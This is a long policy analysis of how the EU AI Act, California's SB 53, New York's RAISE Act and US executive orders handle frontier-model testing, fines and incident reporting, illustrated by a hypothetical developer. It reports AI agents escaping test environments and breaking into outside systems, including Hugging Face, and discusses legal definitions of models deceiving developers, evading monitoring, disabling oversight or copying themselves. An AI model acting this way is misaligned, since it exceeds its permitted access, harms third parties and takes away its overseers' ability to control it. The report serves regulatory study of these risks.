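The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could still be fined the full amount. If Marlow's turnover were €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million, about eleven days' revenue. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at over €9 billion.

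The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act or ignoring an order under Article 93, but it must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Refusing access to a model, failing to answer a request for information and giving a misleading answer are separate grounds with the same maximum fine. A developer that tested its model properly but hid an embarrassing test run could therefore be fined as much as one that never tested.

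Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send Marlow its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. Marlow can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal documents, on condition that they don't pass on what they read. This access matters if the case depends on another company's test results. On appeal, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

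The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step, even a request for information, restarts the five-year period, but the total is normally limited to ten years.

### What signing the Code is worth

Because signatories face lighter scrutiny, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and more detailed ones, as Christoph notes. Lighter scrutiny may be the main benefit of signing for a company in Marlow's position.

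The Code can also affect the size of a fine, because the Commission must take into account the commitments a provider has made under it. Article 101 doesn't specify how much weight these commitments carry, or even that they must count in the provider's favour. If a company broke a specific commitment, that commitment might count against it.

However, breaking the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine. If Marlow put only three samples in its Model Report, the Office would have to show that Marlow had also breached the Act before Marlow could be fined. The Office could more easily get the two missing samples by requesting them under Article 91.

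Signing the Code also does not protect a company from investigation. The Commission has so far put its most probing public questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole Code.

### The first four months

The Commission pressed for access to models before it had the power to compel it. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access to Anthropic's Mythos model, "if needed", once its powers began. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that Anthropic agreed to share the model in June 2026, after months of requests. OpenAI had offered access to one of its new models without a formal demand.

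Two incidents that summer gave the Office its first difficult case. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

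The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv reported that these requests covered how developers protect their models from theft, what access outside evaluators get, and how developers monitor use after release. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

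By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The scientific panel has since contributed questions. The Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The Commission has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

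On 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month. The Commission had not publicly announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93, a qualified alert from the panel or a fine.

If proceedings do open, the companies' obvious defence is that both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's powers. The Commission's guidelines support the opposite view but don't bind a court, so the argument is serious. Even so, it would be strange if the Act required companies to test for dangerous capabilities but didn't cover harm caused by those tests.

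### Staff and political pressure

The Commission argues for starting with dialogue because it helps developers improve their practices and resolves questions without a formal dispute. Dialogue also suits a small regulator, since a company that volunteers its test records saves the Office a great deal of work. But in the summer's incidents, about ten weeks passed between the first reported talks and the news of formal demands, and the companies did not volunteer enough information in that time.

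It is hard to tell whether the Office could do much more. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reports that the Office added 38 people when enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) does not give the Office's total staff, its testing budget or the value of its contracts with evaluators. It does show that the Office has plenty of other work, including transparency rules and banned practices for many AI products. Christoph, writing before the new staff arrived, judged the Office "significantly underresourced" and cited a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

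Trade politics could discourage the Commission from enforcing these rules, because it also negotiates trade for the EU and most of the companies it supervises under them are American. After it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, as The Next Web reported. A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke another threat. There is no public evidence that the threat has slowed the AI Office, which sent its first requests a few weeks later. Four months without proceedings isn't unusual. When the Commission began to enforce its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened a case against X within months, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year.

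In November 2026, Pour Demain and other groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that they also want the EU to be able to verify what providers tell it about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Article 92 already gives the Office the legal power to verify test results. Using that power on even one frontier model would give a much better idea of whether the Office has enough staff.

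## What must developers assess and report in California and New York?

The European Commission can demand a model and test it, but the frontier AI laws of California and New York give no official that power. California's SB 53 relies on developers' documents instead. A developer risks a penalty if it departs from its own published method or misleads people about it, but the law sets no test, no limit on dangerous capabilities and no bar on release. New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first, but the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is close to California's law.

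### Who counts as a frontier developer

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the enacted text, bases its definitions on a threshold of 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold, so the duties can start on the first day of a training run if the developer intends the run to cross it. A frontier developer counts as large only if it earned the $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

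Marlow 4, the invented model from the EU example, took 6.0 × 10^25 operations. Marlow had to red-team it and write a Model Report for the AI Office, but in California the model triggers no duties at all. Suppose Marlow now starts training Marlow 5, with 800 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.92 × 10^26 operations

Marlow's turnover is €2 billion, so it becomes a large frontier developer as soon as this run begins. It could also cross the compute threshold with its old model, Marlow 4, because another 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring that model's total to 1.1 × 10^26.

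Smaller frontier developers don't need a safety framework, but they must still report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The civil penalty applies only to large developers, so the state has few ways to enforce the smaller developers' duties.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

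- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

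California's list is much narrower than the EU Code's. In Marlow's ransomware scenario, each successful attack cost its victim €4 million. Even the total without safeguards, €400 million a year, would fall short of California's threshold, and that total came from a hundred separate attacks. The cyberattack clause also wouldn't apply if a gang directed the model step by step, because the gang would be supervising it. The scenario that took up most of Marlow's work for the AI Office would therefore be irrelevant in California, although an attack in which the model shut down a power grid on its own might count. Harmful manipulation, which every signatory of the EU Code must examine, is not on California's list.

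The exclusion for publicly available information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model". Marlow therefore can't excuse its model's advice on pathogens by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

### The safety framework

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects:

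- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards in response to those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
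- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff follow the framework
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight.

Two provisions of the law together require a large developer to assess its model, though no sentence orders this directly. The law defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a large developer must carry out its framework. A document with no method of assessment would not be a framework, and a developer that published a method but never used it would be in breach. Marlow therefore has to assess Marlow 5 in some way, but it can choose how.

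SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, as a California State Assembly analysis confirms, so Marlow could choose to promise only that "qualified experts will consider the available evidence". If it instead commits to not releasing any model that produces an uplift above 20 percentage points in a novice trial, and Marlow 5 produces an uplift of 25 points, releasing Marlow 5 would violate the framework.

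But Marlow could amend the framework first. The law requires a yearly review, and a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Marlow could apparently raise its limit to 30 points, release the model, and publish its reasons up to a month later. It would still have to summarize the 25-point result at release, so critics could ask why it had raised the limit. Under the EU Code, Marlow would also have to justify the decision to a regulator that can order changes.

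The case for this leniency is that nobody yet knows which practices work. In their Carnegie Endowment report, Scott Singer and twelve co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating early may entrench bad policies but waiting may leave people exposed. They present SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. But a vague framework produces little evidence. The same report says California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, along with other choices. For dangerous capabilities, the level of detail is probably the most important of these choices.

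### The transparency report

A developer must publish the transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators and anything else it did under its framework. The report can be part of the system card, the longer document that many companies already publish with a model.

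The law requires a developer to summarize the assessments it conducted "pursuant to" its framework. If Marlow promised only an expert discussion in its framework, it can comply by summarizing that discussion.

A developer must issue a new report when it substantially modifies a model, but its own framework sets out how it decides which modifications are substantial. In the EU, Marlow had to redo its assessment before letting Marlow 4 run many copies of itself in parallel. If Marlow added the same feature to Marlow 5, whether California required a new report would depend on whether the company's criteria covered new ways of running a model or only further training.

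Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Marlow can therefore send Marlow 5 to outside testers without publishing a transparency report. It can also use the model internally for as long as it likes without one, so the rules on internal use are more important than they look.

### Risks from internal use

A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. Marlow might let Marlow 5 write the company's software and run its experiments, which could give the model a chance to disable monitoring or copy itself elsewhere. A large developer must describe how it manages these risks and send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use.

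In California, a developer that doesn't want to report every three months can specify another reasonable schedule in writing, and the law's text doesn't require the Office to approve it. In New York, the developer must request a different schedule and get the state's agreement.

The word "any" leaves a gap, because a developer that made no assessment during a quarter would have nothing to summarize. Its framework would determine whether it should have made one. If Marlow promised to assess internal risks whenever it gave a model new permissions, the Office could ask about a quarter in which Marlow granted permissions and sent no summary. If Marlow promised only to do so "periodically", the Office would have less basis for asking. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with the framework.

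### Which incidents developers must report

Both states define a critical safety incident as any of the same four events. The first is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

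Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt or the damage reaches $1 billion. If a foreign government stole the weights of Marlow 5, Marlow would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, but it would not have to report the theft to California unless it led to an injury. This is strange for a law about catastrophes, because a warning would be most useful at the time of the theft.

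In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. From 1 January 2027, the Office must publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents every year.

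New York keeps the 24-hour rule but shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours, and that period can start earlier than California's. Suppose Marlow's engineers find logs on a Monday that give them good reason to believe Marlow 5 deceived its monitors, and they confirm it two weeks later. New York's deadline is the first Thursday, because the 72 hours run from when Marlow learned enough for a "reasonable belief". California's deadline runs from discovery, which its law doesn't define. If discovery means confirmation, Marlow would have until 29 days after finding the logs.

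The incidents of summer 2026 showed how little these definitions cover. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face. The law's author, Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish has blamed the compute threshold. But even with a lower threshold, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if it had injured someone, caused $1 billion in damage or involved deceiving the company. Breaking out of a test environment does not obviously count as deception.

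### What New York enacted first

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That version (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) came much closer to requiring tests than SB 53 does.

A large developer would have needed a safety protocol that described "in detail" how it would test whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol would also have had to cover whether that risk would grow if the model evaded control, or if someone misused it, modified it, ran it with more computing power, combined it with other software or used it to create another frontier model. A developer that tested only its public chatbot would have had trouble assessing these risks. Large developers would also have had to record their tests and results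 in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and keep the records for five years after retiring the model.

The ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk would also have covered the company's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation.

Its list of incidents was also broader. A developer would have had to report the theft of weights, a critical failure of its controls or a model acting on its own initiative within 72 hours, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would have had a good chance of qualifying if the model was above the threshold.

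In a memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection was fair as applied to the ban, since the text didn't define unreasonable risk or give developers any way to learn in advance whether the state would agree with their judgment. Courts apply similar standards in negligence cases, but usually after someone has been hurt. The amendments removed the ban rather than making it more specific, and they also removed the named questions and the duty to keep replicable records.

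The first version may have been in force briefly. Its text set the start date at 90 days after it became law, which would have been 19 March 2026. On 27 March, Hochul signed the amendments that moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

| | New York, December 2025 version | New York, final version | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, and some models distilled from them | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
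| Companies with the fullest duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | As in New York's final version |
| Testing | Detailed procedure, with records that others could replicate | Developer's own method, "in detail" | Developer's own method |
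| Release despite unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No rule | No rule |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Theft of weights without injury | Reportable if it showed increased risk | Not reportable | Not reportable |

### Where New York still goes further

California and New York require frameworks and transparency reports on the same subjects, but the wording differs slightly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required documents identical. However, California's framework describes how a developer "approaches" the subjects, while the final text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A promise that experts would consider the evidence might satisfy California but not New York, though this will remain uncertain until an official or a court applies New York's wording.

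A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make the phrase more specific. It may adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting and publication requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks or supply more information after an incident. It could probably use these powers to require details of a novice trial, such as the number of participants and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. It probably could not order Marlow to run such a trial, and a rule restoring the ban on unsafe releases would be hard to defend so soon after the legislature repealed it.

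A large frontier developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed an ownership disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the office's costs. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company need only name owners of 50 percent or more. The statement is valid for two years, or until the model's ownership changes or the information materially changes. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

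This is the only provision in either state's law that sets a condition for operating a frontier model, and the condition is unrelated to the model's capabilities. A company that filed its list of shareholders and paid its fee could still release a model that its own tests showed to be dangerous. The fees may still matter because they give the office money from outside the general state budget. The law divides the costs "pro rata" without specifying whether by revenue, number of models or something else.

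New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York universities. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the law omits the whistleblower protections that California adopted.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares enacted frontier laws, and Illinois is the only state it includes besides California and New York. The Illinois law also requires incident reports, and it uses the same compute threshold, so it also doesn't cover capable models below that threshold.

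### Capable models below the threshold

Anthropic's 2026 models are an example of this problem. On 4 December 2026, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, this figure includes reinforcement learning. The state laws also count reinforcement learning, so the figure can be compared with their threshold.

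In 2025, Anthropic told a writer quoted by Willison that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. Later models were far more capable, but most of those from 2026 still fell below the threshold.

A company whose models all took fewer than 10^26 operations to train is not a frontier developer, so neither law would impose any duties on it, regardless of its revenue or how dangerous its models are.

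A company with even one larger model, or one in training, is a frontier developer. Anthropic may well be one, since Kaplan wrote "most", not "all". A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded the threshold and that several Opus models did not. But the main duties apply to each frontier model separately. For a smaller Claude model, Anthropic would have no legal duty to write a framework, publish a transparency report, summarize the risks of internal use or report an incident. California only encourages frontier developers to report incidents with models below the threshold. New York would still require the ownership filing and the fee because of the larger model.

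Anthropic could choose to apply its framework to every model, but it is unclear whether that commitment would be enforceable. A large developer must comply with its own framework, but the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so a company could argue that the law doesn't cover its promises about smaller models.

Distillation widens the gap. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which can pass on much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the computation. New York's first version covered a distilled model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million would buy about 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the present threshold. The final version has no such clause. Marlow could keep Marlow 5 in-house, distill a Marlow 5 Mini with 4 × 10^25 operations and sell only the Mini. It would have to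 send California confidential summaries about Marlow 5, but apparently wouldn't have to publish a report on the model it sold to the public.

Outsiders would struggle to notice if a model crossed the computation threshold. Neither state requires developers to publish how much computation they used, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. New York's office could probably ask for the number on its disclosure form, but only companies that already count as large frontier developers have to file one. The European Commission can work around this problem by designating a model below its threshold based on its capabilities, but California and New York gave no official that power.

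### Changing the threshold

McCandlish wants a lower compute threshold. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. The argument deserves some credit because it seems to go against Anthropic's own interest, though the company can't see its competitors' figures.

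A threshold of 10^25 would match the EU's presumption and cover Marlow 4, and the revenue test would still spare small companies the fullest duties. But better algorithms would allow capable models to be trained with less compute than the new threshold, as they did with the old one. McCandlish himself argues that rules should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Another option would be to apply the duties to every general model that a large frontier developer releases. California's SB 53 already takes a similar approach in its whistleblower provisions, which cover catastrophic risks from any foundation model at a frontier developer, regardless of the model's training compute.

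The California Department of Technology invites comments on the definitions on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a definition is simple, whether companies can tell in advance that it covers them, and whether outsiders can check it. A compute threshold is simple and lets companies tell in advance whether they are covered, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that it is hard for outsiders to check.

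Governor Gavin Newsom separately ordered state agencies in September 2026 to work on new safety measures (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The recommendations that followed in November call for state standards, independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California. All of this needs legislation. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, Moses notes, and an urgency clause to speed one up needs a two-thirds vote. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore leave the 10^26 threshold in place until January 2028.

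## How has US executive policy on testing changed since 2023?

The United States has no federal law like California's. Presidents have instead issued executive orders, which direct government agencies. A successor can cancel these orders in a day. President Biden used an order to make developers report their test results. President Trump canceled it and relied on voluntary testing, but in 2026 his administration began to influence when companies released their most powerful models and who could use them first.

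### The duty to report, 2023 to 2025

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing or intending to develop a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training plans, explain how they protected their model weights, and share their red-teaming results. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

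The order did not require anyone to run those tests. Marlow 5, the hypothetical model trained with 1.92 × 10^26 operations, would have been above the threshold, so Marlow would have had to report the 25-point uplift from its novice trial. If Marlow had not run the trial, it would have had no result to report. The order also set no limit on dangerous capabilities and did not stop companies from releasing models with alarming results.

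In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the reports on a regular schedule. Every quarter, a company would have had to notify the department if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions, including questions about red-teaming. The department never finished the rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. If the rule had been final by then, it would have survived the revocation, and the department would normally have needed a second rulemaking to repeal it.

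### Testing by agreement

The voluntary side of Biden's policy lasted longer. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published the results. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not require publication and did not cover the other frontier developers.

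Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. Carvao (2025) described the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". CAISI became the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, according to SSTI, and kept the job of making voluntary agreements with developers.

CAISI signed three more agreements in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CIO Dive reports that these also cover evaluations before and after release. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the administration's priorities, and CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. Meta was not among the five companies.

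Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for an administration that had favored innovation without guardrails. The main cause was Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Officials disagreed about what to do next. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, suggested safety reviews like the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of medicines, and colleagues had to walk the idea back, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

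### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of it is about defending government networks, but section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up a system for testing models.

They had to develop a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the military's own, decides whether each model qualifies after consulting other officials. Because the threshold is based on ability, it can cover a skilled hacking model that falls below the state laws' compute threshold, but developers can't calculate in advance whether a model will qualify. The threshold is classified, and officials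 share it only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The public may have to wait longer, and the order does not limit how long the partners can have a model before the public does.

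The section ends by stating that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also sets no pass mark and no rules for what developers should do about a bad result. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short.

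### Why the tests measure hacking

Biden's order covered biological weapons, self-replication and hacking, while the benchmarks under Trump's order cover only hacking. If Marlow 5 greatly helped novices with pathogens but was mediocre at hacking, it would not meet the Trump order's definition of a covered frontier model.

The narrower focus is partly a response to Mythos, but it also suits the order's remedy, which is early access. If hospitals, banks and software companies get a model that finds software flaws a few weeks before everyone else, they can fix many of those flaws before attackers have the same tool. The order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. A few weeks' notice would do much less against a new pathogen, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. The government would need strong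 safeguards or a power to withhold the model to address that danger, and the order provides neither.

Classifying the benchmarks also makes some sense, because developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen, and a list of what the NSA considers hard to hack would interest foreign governments. But it also keeps independent researchers from checking whether the tests are any good, or whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities.

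CAISI handles testing for other dangers. NIST's page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, puts it in charge of unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Marlow could therefore have CAISI examine its pathogen results under a voluntary agreement. The page does not mention loss of control, but its wording is broad enough that it could be included.

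That omission became more awkward in the summer. Days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their models' break-ins, the White House said it had finalized its hacking tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). A hacking benchmark would show that such a model can break in, but not how likely it is to attempt a break-in that nobody asked for.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

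On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which led the company to withdraw them. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over that group. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes a public statement in which OpenAI mentioned partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list. But CNN reported that chief executive Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman had little reason to exaggerate the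 government's role to his own staff. In public, he called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to make the model available to everyone that day.

CNN's source said that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that the model had not crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyber risk in its own safety framework. Both can be true, because "Critical" is the framework's highest level and a model can be dangerous well below it. Still, the government restricted a model that its developer was ready to release, without publishing any test result to explain why.

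On 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad one.

Officials' influence over early access went beyond this one model. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, telling reporters that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026).

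### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Three days later, White House staff went through it with a selected group of companies, which agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The White House said it had no plans to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, so the White House was choosing to keep it private.

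Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the meetings. They said that:

- a covered model must be closed, meaning that the developer does not let the public download it, and must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though the framework does not clearly define either phrase
- during the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it
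- officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, so no single office is responsible
- companies should submit models that are close to their final form.

The last point helps the testers, because results from an early version may not apply to the released one. The limits on employees' access could matter even more, because if they apply to the developer's own staff, the framework restricts internal use of an unreleased model, which neither California nor New York does.

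The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Once people have downloaded a model, neither the developer nor the government can take it back, and anyone can try to remove its safeguards. A test before release would be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. A practical explanation for the exclusion is that many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that". But that explanation doesn't show why an American developer of a powerful open model should be exempt.

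Secrecy also puts smaller companies at a disadvantage. Semafor noted before the meeting that a firm the White House had not briefed might have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, arguing that keeping it secret entrenches the biggest developers. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers and who has access to it among the questions outsiders could not answer.

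### CAISI's place in the new system

CAISI has become less independent since the order, and possibly less open. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal story. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials to ask about the reported pause (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). NIST's page does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, but this doesn't show whether the pause ended or how far it applied to American models.

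In September, Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). By October, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties listed on its page are close to those of 2025.

The US AI testing agency's management is changing more than its duties. In October the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). An official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The same month, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating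 AI policy across the government.

Bringing the testers closer to decision-makers could speed up reviews. It could also make it harder for the testers to report results the White House doesn't want, and they have little legal protection if they do. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Congress has never written CAISI's responsibilities into law. The administration can therefore reassign them without Congress, just as it changed the name.

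### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the system is voluntary in name only. It says the export controls, the GPT-5.6 delay and the secret framework together amount to a licensing regime, though it accepts that no single step created one. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had already described the export controls alone as "effectively creating a licensing regime". The administration replies that it approves nothing and that companies take part by choice.

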